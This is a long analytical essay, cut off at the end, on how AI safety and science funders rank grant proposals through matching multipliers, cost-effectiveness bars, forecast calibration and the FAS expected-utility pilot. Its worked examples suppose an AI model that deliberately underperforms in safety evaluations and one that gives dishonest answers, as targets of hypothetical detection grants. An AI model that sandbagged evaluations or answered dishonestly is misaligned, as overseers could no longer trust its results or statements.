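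Giving project A $100,000 does 750 points of good, and giving it $200,000 does 1,000. If a $100,000 pledge attracts another $100,000, the multiplier is 1,000 ÷ 750, or 1.33, so A's first $1,000 counts as 13.3 points instead of 10.

The multiplier is accurate only if the pledge caused the donations, but the fund will also match gifts that donors had already promised and gifts from people who had never heard of the pledge. If half of A's outside money would have arrived anyway, the pledge brought in only $50,000. A's total value at $150,000 is 937.5 points, which gives a multiplier of 1.25. Recommenders may not be adjusting for this. *SFF is very suboptimal* says that several probably left the matching settings at their defaults, and that the organisers explained the details only at the very end.

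### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The fund expected to recommend $10–20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. Of this, $8.83 million was new matching pledges to 29 organisations. About 86% of the money went to work on AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks. The Main Track covered everything. The Freedom Track gave extra weight to preventing concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track gave extra weight to using AI to help the disempowered.

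| Track | Recommenders | Expected | Recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic mean | – | – | $3.58 million | – |

On average, a Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness recommender, which shows how much the allocation depends on the funder's curves. The track names explain little of the difference, because only $1.11 million went to applications aimed at freedom alone and the fund says recommenders often crossed between tracks.

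This was the fifth main round in a row to exceed its forecast, going by the totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Tallinn sets the total at the end, after seeing what the recommenders would do with the money, so neither applicants nor recommenders can know the funding bar in advance.

Because the curves already exist, the fund can estimate how it would distribute more money without holding another round of reviews. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would receive $780,000 of the smaller sum and $950,000 of the larger. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, would receive $220,000 of the smaller sum and $1.21 million of the larger. The recommenders apparently thought METR could use far more money, although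 the recommenders' shares of the budget also changed between the two simulations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund forecast $20–40 million in funding for 2026, with $14–28 million for its three original tracks and $6–12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The fund planned to announce results for the original tracks in September and for the separate rounds by the end of November.

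Habryka has built a competing version of the S-process called Lightcone Commons, which aims to run a round every three months. It pays evaluators 2% of the money they recommend, so someone who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether or not the projects succeed.

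## Coefficient Giving and other large funders: numerical targets and expert judgement

Coefficient Giving spends many times more on AI safety than the LTFF and SFF combined, and its AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on judgement. It also has a numerical funding bar, but 80,000 Hours reports that the funder uses it only for global health and wellbeing. The bar was a 2,000-fold social return on each dollar until July 2026 and has been 1,000-fold since then.

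### What a 2,000-fold return means

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the unit as the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The funder assumes that a 1% rise in income is equally good for anyone who gets it, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who earns $500 a year. A 2,000-fold return is therefore 20 times as good as giving the money to people who earn $500 a year.

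To compare health with income, the funder values a year of healthy life at $100,000 in these units, so the 2,000-fold bar meant buying a healthy year for every $50 spent. The $100,000 comes from a wide range of estimates. In most studies, people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for another healthy year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000.

Long shots can clear the bar too, because the funder treats a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return like a near-certain 3,000-fold one.

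Like the LTFF's, this bar falls when the funder has more money to give. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced the cut to 1,000-fold, the level of 2022–23. The funder lowered the bar mainly because it expected far more money in the coming years from its main donors and others, though it warned that this money depends on volatile assets and might not arrive.

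### Applying the bar to research

Staff estimate returns with back-of-the-envelope calculations. One example in Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) is a $320,000 trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff guessed that the drug would cut patients' death rate from 6% to 5.4%, that 60% of 5.5 million patients would take it, and that each death prevented would save 27 healthy years:

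5.5 million × 60% × 0.6% ≈ 20,000 deaths prevented a year

20,000 × 27 × $100,000 = $54 billion a year

$54 billion × 1 year × 40% chance of success ÷ $7 million ≈ 3,000

The $7 million covers all the later trials and the rollout as well as this grant, so the funder does not take credit for other people's spending. The "1 year" is the counterfactual, because Open Philanthropy assumes that its research grants only bring forward treatments that would eventually exist anyway. It calls the number of years "highly debatable", and most of its research estimates use between two and seven years.

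More than a year after making the grant, staff thought the chance of success should have been 30% and the gain should have been three years. They also thought widespread use would take 18 years instead of eight, by which time fewer people would have tuberculosis. If cases fall by 2% a year, as the original estimate assumed, the return becomes about 5,700. The estimate nearly doubled before the trial had produced a result, and the change in the number of years gained outweighed the other two changes.

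Staff test their estimates by trying pessimistic inputs. A grant to develop a portable scanner for lead in paint had an estimated return of 6,500, which stayed above the 2,000 threshold when they made any one input pessimistic. But if the countries adopting the scanner had half as much of the world's lead problem as estimated, and its developers deserved half as much of the credit, the return would have been about 1,600, below the threshold. Staff considered both of these lower figures plausible. Open Philanthropy says it never decides on these calculations alone, and also considers the grantee's leadership and track record, as well as possible benefits not included in the calculations.

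### What happens when the project is about AI safety

Suppose a team asks for $200,000 to develop a test that reveals when an AI model is deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations. The funder wants to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, each losing 30 healthy years. Valued at $100,000 each, those years are worth $300 trillion. The funder guesses that the test has a 30% chance of working and that, if it works, there is a 20% chance that leading developers will use it. It also assumes that the grant would give them the test two years earlier, and that each year of use would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 100,000.

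0.30 × 0.20 × 2 × 0.00001 × $300 trillion ÷ $200,000 = 1,800

The project clears the bar of 1,000. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Return over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the test works | 30% | 15% to 45% | 900 to 2,700 |
| Chance developers use it | 20% | 10% to 40% | 900 to 3,600 |
| Years gained | 2 | 1 to 4 | 900 to 3,600 |
| Fall in risk per year of use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 180 to 18,000 |

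The result depends mostly on the estimated fall in risk. A grantmaker could spend weeks on the other three inputs and still not know whether the project deserved the money. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the fall in risk, and a 100-fold range is, if anything, too narrow.

The size of the catastrophe matters almost as much. If it would kill all eight billion people, the return rises to 144,000. The death toll cancels out when a funder compares two projects that aim to prevent the same catastrophe, but the funder still has to compare how much each project reduces the risk. A common unit such as the healthy year therefore helps a funder choose between AI safety and malaria, but does little to help it rank AI safety proposals.

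This may be why grantmakers in the field calculate less. According to an 80,000 Hours guide by a former Coefficient Giving employee, they usually combine personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. They reserve back-of-the-envelope calculations for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress. A grantmaker can look up how similar bills fared, and will find out within a few years whether this one passed. But even if they estimate that a campaign would raise a bill's chances from 20% to 25%, they still have to judge how much good the bill would do.

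Even forecasts on narrow questions can be far off. Before its 2026 call for projects that help people into high-impact careers, Coefficient Giving estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and it received 474.

Much of the judgement is about people. Grantmakers ask former colleagues and neutral experts about an applicant, since applicants may exaggerate. They consider whether a think tank's founder would impress politicians, or whether someone who shouted at a previous team has changed. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that would let him reject a proposal fastest, which leaves more time for the best ones.

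Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a speculative grant that succeeded. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 at a time, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The chief executive says that many of the most important grantees did not look important at first. This supports making speculative grants, but if the best projects look ordinary at the application stage, they will be hard to identify by any ranking method, including an experienced grantmaker's judgement.

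The letter also says that many of the best grants were far above the funding bar, but only after staff had recruited a founder or practically incubated the organisation. Nobody had proposed those projects before then, so no scoring system could have ranked them.

### How well the funder forecasts its grants

Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving can attach forecasts to a grant, such as an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew it. Prieto (2022) checked these forecasts in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts across all its causes. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had marked 743 as true or false.

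Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The table uses the counts that Open Philanthropy published with the report.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
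| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

The forecasts were well calibrated, except that only five of the eight near-certain ones came true. Eight is a small sample, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the misses. If each forecast had an independent 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. About half of all the events happened, so a grantmaker who said 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without helping the funder tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score rewards forecasters for making that distinction as well as for calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better.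 Saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, a modest improvement on 0.25. Poor calibration added only about 0.004 to the score. The forecasts' main weakness was resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. They scored 0.037 for resolution, out of a possible 0.25.

Staff typically spent seconds or minutes on a forecast, which may explain the low resolution. Untrained volunteers in a large forecasting tournament averaged 0.21, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150, but both groups answered different questions from the staff and could update their answers.

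The check has several weaknesses. The person who made a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true, and could have unintentionally judged doubtful cases generously. The accuracy figures omit 45% of the forecasts that had come due. Many of these were waiting for a renewal decision, and staff left others unjudged for reasons such as vague wording. Forecasts about distant events were as accurate as those about near ones, perhaps because grantmakers avoided the hardest long-range questions. The funder recorded forecasts only for grants it approved, so they cannot show whether it rejected better projects.

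The figures are more than four years old and appear to be the latest the funder has published. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026 but says its own grantmakers still often forecast grant outcomes.

*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar exercise at GiveWell, which recommends global health programmes. Of 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. Staff were slightly too confident about events they considered likely, and both staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines.

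Forecasting milestones well does not show that a funder estimates impact well. A grantmaker could correctly predict that the team with the $200,000 project would hire two engineers, publish on time and apply for more money, and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about how much the test reduces risk. Reaching a milestone also does not show that the grant caused it. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in an internal Open Philanthropy document that the funder might never know whether its grant caused a success, but could at least check whether the success happened.

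GiveWell has tried forecasting something closer to impact. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that its later estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. In April 2023 it did not have enough new data to make the estimate.

### What the large open calls publish

Several funders invite proposals from anyone and publish their criteria for judging them. The Alignment Project has five criteria, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* says an application must pass all of them, so a brilliant idea cannot make up for a weak team. The size of the request does not affect an applicant's chances if the budget is justified.

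The rules would exclude some projects that offer good value for money. AISI wants proposals to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", and grants normally start at £50,000. The $10,000 re-run of a published safety test would probably meet neither requirement, although it offered more impact per dollar than the detector.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave first-round applicants up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. Each shortlisted applicant then spent a few weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor from AISI. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final version, and a selection board made the decision.

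This process rejected about seven in eight applicants on the short form alone, and AISI does not give them individual feedback. Its guidance includes no weights or pass marks, so an applicant cannot tell how the panel would choose between two proposals that both pass. Other funders in the coalition can also score applications by their own criteria, which the guidance does not list.

Schmidt Sciences, which helps fund the Alignment Project, also ran its own calls for proposals in spring 2026. It offered up to $5 million for research on understanding and controlling advanced AI, and $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability. The Alignment Project's rules do not show how Schmidt Sciences weighs a proposal's likely impact against its feasibility.

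The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences. Its *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity research, lists eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, plans for peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. It gives no weights, which could easily decide the result with this many criteria.

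Suppose reviewers score proposals from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, one of which is impact. One proposal gets 5 for impact and 3 for everything else, and another gets 2 for impact and 4 for everything else. With equal weights, the first averages 3.25 and the second 3.75, so the less valuable project ranks higher. If impact counts for half the total, the first scores 4 and the second 3, which reverses the ranking.

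The fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals across several calls and gave them over $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits "a rigorous review process" but doesn't describe it or give scores. The Forum, an industry body whose founding members are the same four AI companies, took over the fund after its original manager announced its own closure in June 2025. The most recent call listed on the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page ended in January 2025.

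Coefficient Giving also publishes guidance. Its call for technical AI safety research describes what the funder wants in each research area, and Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance lists assessment criteria. The funder weighs these criteria together, without awarding points for each.

### The criticism that grantmakers invented their methods

Critics, including at least one applicant whom several of these funders turned down, argue that AI safety grantmakers devised their methods without learning from established foundations. Most of the grantmakers came from AI safety research or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The critics say hardly any had made grants anywhere else.

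They also say that grantmakers cannot learn from experience in this field, because they may not discover whether their grants reduced the risk of catastrophe until it is too late to choose differently. They argue that grantmakers without training or feedback fund what feels familiar, so former researchers fund more research at the expense of political advocacy.

The critics want funders to adopt written rubrics that award points for specific achievements. A grantmaker could overrule the total score but would have to explain why.

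Some grantmakers reply that applicants would chase the points. For example, an advocacy group that earns points for meetings with congressional staff could arrange dozens of useless ones. The critics suggest that a rubric could also score the quality of the meetings, but someone would have to judge that quality and might still favour familiar people and ideas.

Another reply is that knowledge of AI safety matters more than grantmaking experience. 80,000 Hours treats a baseline understanding of the field as essential, and also values experience in hiring or venture capital. But it says an experienced grantmaker from a major foundation could be a strong candidate without a formal background in AI safety, which concedes part of the critics' case.

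The complaint about experience applies more to the private funders than to UK AISI. Two public bodies that routinely fund British science and industry ran the evaluation for an earlier AISI call. AISI reports that more than 150 external reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed these, and AISI chose 20.

The complaint about feedback is harder to answer. A rubric would make decisions easier to compare and challenge, but the funder would still have to guess how many points each achievement deserves.

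## Multiplying probability by value: the Federation of American Scientists pilot

Some rubrics award points for feasibility and importance and add them together, but a funder estimating expected impact would multiply the probability of success by its value. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US science-policy nonprofit, tried this approach. It asked reviewers how likely each project was to succeed and how much success would be worth, and planned to combine the answers itself. The proposals were in biology, but the method would suit any field in which reviewers can estimate both.

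FAS hoped to correct a bias against risky projects, which many researchers believe is built into the way science funders rate proposals.

### How ordinary ratings can punish risk

Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, argues that the usual review process works against risky projects at every stage. Reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh feasibility against potential, so a doubt about feasibility can decide a reviewer's score. When the panel meets, reviewers move their scores towards their colleagues', and criticism moves them further than praise. The funder then averages the scores and compares the average with a cutoff close to the best possible score.

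The averaging does damage because strong projects already score close to the best possible score, so one enthusiastic reviewer can help them much less than one hostile reviewer can hurt them. On the NIH's scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. Suppose the cutoff is 2.5 and three reviewers have given a project 2. A fourth who thinks it is the best proposal of the decade can only give it a 1, which improves the average from 2 to 1.75. A fourth who hates it can give it a 9, which worsens the average to 3.75 and puts the project outside the cutoff.

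Experiments support the other two complaints. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, cite work by Lane and colleagues in which negative evaluations from other panel members heavily swayed reviewers' scores and positive ones did not. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested how 605 experienced reviewers responded to a proposal's weaknesses. Each read two short summaries, written as if by a colleague who had studied the proposals. One described a project with no weaknesses, and the other described a project with moderate weaknesses in the lead researcher, the method or both. A proposal's risks predicted the scores more strongly than its strengths did. Reviewers' own tolerance for risk, inferred from a personality questionnaire, made no difference.

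These results don't quite establish a bias. A weak method lowers a project's chance of success, and its expected impact should fall in proportion. The reviewers were biased only if they marked projects down by more than that, which the experiment could not measure because the projects were invented and had no true chance of success. The experiment also varied the weaknesses much more than the strengths, since every summary described important and novel work.

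Evidence from real decisions supports this. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study that found the European Research Council, a large public funder, was biased against applicants with a history of high-risk research. Most of the bias arose in the first stage, when panel members saw only a CV and a brief description of the project. The Alignment Project also makes its largest cut based on a short form, so it could have the same problem.

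Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, give a theoretical reason to expect this even from reviewers who don't dislike risk. They assume that scientists value research by how much it changes people's beliefs. A journal's reviewers can tell whether a finished result surprised them, but a funder's reviewers have to predict the result from the beliefs they already hold.

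In their example, an experiment would settle whether there is life on Mars. 70% of scientists are almost certain that there isn't, and the other 30% are almost certain that there is. Learning the answer is worth 1 to anyone it surprises and 0 to everyone else. A researcher who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70% of the field, so she values the experiment at 0.7. A researcher who doesn't believe in it expects to surprise 30% and values the experiment at 0.3. But if reviewers consider only what they themselves would learn, they all value it at zero, because each thinks they already know the answer.

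The reviewers do better if they ask what the whole field would learn. Then 70% of them value the experiment at 0.3 and 30% value it at 0.7, an average of 0.42. So the wording of the question matters a great deal, at least in this deliberately extreme case. Gross and Bergstrom claim only that review before the work favours different projects from review afterwards, not that it is worse for science overall.

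Their argument also implies a limit to what multiplication can achieve. A reviewer who is sure that a method won't work will put its chance of success at 1%, and the project will get a low score however valuable its result would be. Asking for probability and value separately can stop a reviewer from ignoring the value, but it can't correct a wrong probability.

### Franzoni and Stephan's method

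FAS took the idea of multiplying probability by value from the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, who break a proposal's risk down into the project's possible findings, the probability of each, and the value of each.

They then split the probability in two. A project can fail because the thing it is looking for doesn't exist, or because its method can't find it. The chance of success is the chance that the result is possible multiplied by the chance that the method would then obtain it. The $80,000 detector of dishonest answers had a 10% chance of its big success. A reviewer might have reached that figure by giving a 50% chance that language models carry any readable sign of dishonesty, and a 20% chance that this researcher's method would find it if they do:

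0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

The split can help a funder decide what to do next. If the doubt is mostly about whether the sign exists, one cheap experiment might settle it for every project of this kind. If the doubt is mostly about the method, another team might succeed where this one fails.

Reviewers also consider a secondary outcome, something useful that the project might produce besides its main goal. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of IceCube, a telescope that detects subatomic particles called neutrinos with sensors deep in the Antarctic ice. The team placed its first sensors too shallow because it had assumed that the ice would be clear enough at about 500 metres, which was wrong by 1,000 metres. Those sensors still turned out to be excellent at detecting exploding stars, and the drilling taught glaciologists about deep ice. A reviewer who had considered only the main goal would have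 undervalued the project.

The reviewer gives each outcome a probability and a value from 0 to 100, and the funder calculates the project's overall score. The reviewer gives two numbers for a project with one outcome and four for a project with two, compared with six scores on the NIH form of the time.

The same numbers show how risky each project is. An 80% chance of a result worth 25 and a 20% chance of a result worth 100 both have an expected value of 20. Their standard deviations, which measure how far outcomes typically are from that average, are 10 and 40. A programme meant to encourage risk can ignore the difference, and a more cautious one can favour the first project.

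However, the calculation doesn't distinguish a well-founded 20% from a guessed 20%. Franzoni and Stephan say reviewers should first judge whether they know enough to give a meaningful probability, and that funders should handle the remaining proposals separately. If a project's value is clear but reviewers can't estimate its chance of success, they suggest a small grant to reach a first milestone, with more money to follow. IceCube began this way, with $50,000 in 1988 to study the clarity of the ice. Many AI safety proposals probably belong in this group, though their value is often as hard to estimate as their chance of success.

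Franzoni and Stephan describe the advantages of their method as untested hypotheses. By late 2023 they were piloting it with the Danish funder Novo Nordisk. Franzoni has also studied how accurate reviewers' estimates are.

### What the reviewers did in 2023

FAS ran its pilot with the forecasting site Metaculus. As Wu explains in *Predicting Progress* (2024), the pilot used five proposals for focused research organisations, nonprofits that would each spend about $50 million over five years on one well-defined problem. According to Metaculus' *fro casting*, the projects would test antibodies, monitor molecules in the human body, reduce antibiotic resistance in fish farming, study the genes of viruses that infect bacteria, and map how neurons respond to one another.

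FAS agreed two milestones with each team, one that the team felt confident of reaching and one that was more ambitious. It recruited four to six specialists for each proposal and received 19 complete reviews, between three and six per proposal. For each milestone, the reviewers forecast:

- the probability that the team would reach it before 2031, if someone funded the project by 2025
- the average score, from 1 to 10, that a panel of experts would give its scientific impact in 2032
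- the average score that the panel would give its impact on society

For the impact scores, they gave a median and a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. They also explained their reasoning, which turned out to be essential for understanding how they had interpreted the milestones.

Leaving aside complaints about the proposals themselves, two thirds of the participants were positive about the exercise or thought it worth pursuing. They said that they normally let doubts about feasibility lower their opinion of a project's impact, and that being asked about the two separately discouraged this. Some were less sure of their numbers. One found it interesting to estimate probabilities but added, "I don't think I guess very well."

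Several reviewers also liked not having to score the researchers' reputation and track record, which they considered biased measures, but a few complained that they couldn't tell who would do the work. The proposals were only two to four pages long, including background material, and contained little detail about methods, so the forecasts are probably worse than they would have been with full applications.

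Nobody scored the pilot's five proposals in the ordinary way for comparison, so the pilot can't show whether the new method favours riskier projects. Wu suggests that a public funder could find out by adding the forecasts to some of its normal panels without letting them affect decisions, then comparing the projects each method would have chosen.

There are no accuracy results yet either, and there may never be many. The forecasts apply only if the project receives funding, and FAS had no money to give, so if nobody else funded a project, there will be no outcome to compare with its forecasts. For the other projects, the wait will be long. Metaculus' *What will be the average impact score* (2023), which is about the fish-farming project, closed to forecasts in December 2023 and is due to be settled in January 2033. An AI safety funder that expects AI to transform the world within a few years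 would need milestones it could check much sooner.

### A scale on which each point doubles the impact

On the pilot's scale, a score of 5 means twice the impact of a 4 and four times the impact of a 3. FAS chose doubling because a few research projects matter far more than the rest, and because it lets reviewers distinguish the exceptional ones. To convert a score into units of impact, FAS raises 2 to the power of the score, so a 4 equals 16 units and an 8 equals 256.

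A funder has to make this conversion before multiplying by the probability. Compare a safe project that scores 4 with a risky one that scores 8:

| | Score | Chance of success | Score × chance | Impact × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 4 | 90% | 3.6 | 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 |
| Risky project | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 256 × 0.2 = 51.2 |

If the funder multiplies the raw scores by the probabilities, the safe project wins easily. If it converts the scores from the doubling scale first, the risky project has more than three times the expected value of the safe one, and would still win with a 6% chance of success. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023), which sets out the method, could lead a funder to use the raw scores, because it defines an outcome's value as a score on the doubling scale and then multiplies that value by the probability. The later report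 on the pilot converts the scores first.

The doubling scale also magnifies mistakes. If the risky project really deserves a 6, its expected impact is 12.8 and it should lose. Overrating a project's value by only two points quadruples its expected impact, the same effect as raising its estimated chance of success from 20% to 80%.

To help reviewers use the scale consistently, FAS asked a few other life scientists to score the average R01, a common NIH grant of $1–2 million. Their scores averaged 5.2 (±1.5) for scientific impact and 3.1 for social impact. Scientists thus commonly differed from the average by a factor of nearly three, even for a type of grant they all knew. One reviewer suggested asking everyone to score the same example at the start, so the funder could see who was generous and who was strict.

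The R01 scores suggest that people didn't take the doubling literally. Converted into impact, the scores average about 23 units, or 11 to 23 units per $1 million. By the same method, the best of the five $50 million proposals scores about 200 units, or 4 per $1 million. These scientists may think that large projects are poor value. But a $50 million project would need a scientific score of about 10, the top of the scale, to match an R01's impact per dollar, and few reviewers will call a proposal "paradigm-shifting" just because it is expensive. This problem didn't affect comparisons within the pilot, where every project cost the same, but a funder choosing between a $10,000 project and a $10 million one would have to account for it.

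At the bottom of the scale, a score of 1 means no impact or a negative one, yet the formula converts it into 2 units of good. That hardly matters beside a project worth 200, but reviewers have no way to report that a project would do harm, which the LTFF's negative votes allowed.

### Adding up two milestones

FAS first combines each milestone's scientific and social scores. It converts both into impact and takes the average. Proposal 2's first milestone scored 6.41 for science and 3.72 for society, which gives:

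(2^6.41 + 2^3.72) ÷ 2 = (85 + 13) ÷ 2 = 49 units

The higher score dominates, so a project of great value to science loses little by having none for society.

The second milestone comes to 246 units in the same way. In this proposal the milestones are sequential, meaning that the team must reach the first to reach the second, and the value of the second includes the value of the first. If u₁ and u₂ are the values and P₁ and P₂ the probabilities, the expected impact is:

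u₁P₁ + (u₂ − u₁)P₂

The first milestone contributes its full value whenever the team reaches it. The second contributes only what it adds. The reviewers gave the two milestones average chances of 88% and 36%:

49 × 0.88 + (246 − 49) × 0.36 = 114 units

Most of this comes from the ambitious milestone, which the reviewers thought would probably fail.

Proposal 5 has independent outcomes. Either can happen without the other, and neither value includes the other. The reviewers' scores make them worth 73 and 53 units, with chances of 55% and 40%. Expected values add, so the total is simply:

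u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ = 73 × 0.55 + 53 × 0.40 = 61 units

Wu and Dworkin and the report on the pilot both give a different formula, which produces a total of 34. They begin correctly by listing the possible cases. The project might achieve only the first outcome, only the second, or both. If P₁₂ is the chance of both, the expected impact is:

u₁(P₁ − P₁₂) + u₂(P₂ − P₁₂) + (u₁ + u₂)P₁₂

Multiplying out the first two terms gives u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ − (u₁ + u₂)P₁₂. The last term then adds (u₁ + u₂)P₁₂ back, and the two cancel, leaving u₁P₁ + u₂P₂. Both papers leave out the last term when they simplify, and so keep the subtraction:

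u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ − (u₁ + u₂)P₁₂

For independent outcomes, P₁₂ is P₁ × P₂, which is 0.22 here, so the formula wrongly subtracts 28 units from proposal 5's value. The mistake is clearest when both outcomes are certain, because every probability is then 1 and the formula values the project at zero.

Franzoni and Stephan make the opposite mistake by adding (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂ to the correct total. This counts twice the case where both outcomes happen, and would give proposal 5 about 89 units. A funder adopting any of these formulas for independent outcomes should replace it with the plain sum. The sum is correct even when one outcome makes the other more likely, as long as neither outcome's value includes the other's.

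The report on the pilot gives the reviewers' average forecasts but no totals, so the error didn't change any published result, though it could easily have changed a ranking. The table applies the correct formulas to all five proposals.

| Proposal | Milestone 1 | Milestone 2 | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sequential) | 195 units at 80% | 301 units at 41% | 200 |
| 2 (sequential) | 49 units at 88% | 246 units at 36% | 114 |
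| 3 (sequential) | 111 units at 68% | 238 units at 34% | 118 |
| 4 (unclear) | 55 units at 72% | 76 units at 47% | 49 or 76 |
| 5 (independent) | 73 units at 55% | 53 units at 40% | 61 |

Proposal 4 would first build a tool to stimulate and record a worm's neurons, then use it to build a model that predicts how they respond. FAS had classed these milestones as sequential, which gives the proposal a total of 49 units. But one reviewer gave the model a lower scientific score than the tool, which makes no sense if the model's value includes the tool's. If all the reviewers were valuing the model separately, the total is 76. Proposal 5, at 61, ranks above or below proposal 4 depending on how the reviewers read the question. With the mistaken formula, proposal 5 would fall to 34 and rank below proposal 4 even if proposal 4 scores only 49. Wu recommends writing "complete milestone 1 and" into the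 wording of every later milestone that depends on an earlier one.

These totals are approximate. If the published scores are plain averages, converting them understates the reviewers' average estimate of impact. For example, scores of 6 and 10 average 8, which converts to 256 units, but converting each score first gives 64 and 1,024 units, which average 544. According to the report's appendix, FAS averaged the converted values and then turned the result back into a score, which would avoid this problem.

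In either case, the totals are also approximate because they multiply an average probability by an average value. Suppose one reviewer gives a project an 80% chance of 100 units and another gives it a 20% chance of 400. Both expect 80 units, but the averages, 50% and 250, multiply to 125. Each proposal also had its own small group of reviewers, so some of the gap between 200 and 61 may reflect more generous reviewers instead of better science.

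### Loopholes, failures and what would happen anyway

A forecast is less useful when the milestone it refers to is vague. One team promised to screen tens of thousands of viral genes and publish "promising new interactions", and a reviewer pointed out that a team could meet such a target without achieving much. Vague milestones make success more likely but less valuable. If a reviewer estimates the probability of meeting the milestone as written, but the value of achieving what it was meant to achieve, the product of the two is too high.

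For example, an AI safety team might promise to "release a working detector of dishonest answers". Suppose it has a 20% chance of building one that works on commercial models, which would score 8, and a 70% chance of building one that works only on a toy model, which would score 3. The expected impact is 0.20 × 256 + 0.70 × 8, or about 57 units. A reviewer who applies the score of 8 to the whole 90% chance of releasing a detector gets about 230 units.

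Applicants who write their own milestones benefit from making them vague, so Wu would have the funder's staff or the reviewers write them. Some flexibility is still worthwhile. The fish-farming team promised to cut antibiotic resistance by 90% in one strain of bacteria without naming the strain or the technique, which would let it switch to another if its first choice failed.

The pilot also gave no credit for failure. Wu and Dworkin acknowledge that a failed project can still be useful, because other scientists learn to avoid the method, but they left this out to save reviewers' time. This lowers the scores of risky projects most, and those are the projects FAS wanted to help. Suppose a clear negative result would score 4, or 16 units, for either project in the earlier comparison. The risky project fails 80% of the time, so it would gain 12.8 units, while the safe one would gain 1.6.

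Finally, a funder needs to know the counterfactual impact, which Wu and Dworkin call the "but for" effect. To calculate it, reviewers must estimate each outcome's probability both with and without the grant. FAS skipped the second estimate by assuming that nothing would happen without the grant, since focused research organisations are meant for work that universities and companies neglect. This assumption accepts the applicants' own case for funding. If proposal 2's milestones had a 50% and a 10% chance of happening anyway, the grant would add only 70 of the 114 units. The second estimate matters more for AI safety projects, which often have several possible funders and rival teams. A 2026 exercise with 18 AI safety proposals asked forecasters for both estimates.

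## Forecasting results with and without the grant: 18 AI safety proposals in 2026

The reviewers in the FAS pilot estimated each project's chance of success with funding, and FAS assumed that nothing would happen without it. In August 2026, the company FutureSearch used an AI forecaster to estimate what would happen both with and without a grant for 18 AI safety proposals that needed funding. FutureSearch sells access to the forecaster and employs the author of the write-up, so the write-up is also a product demonstration.

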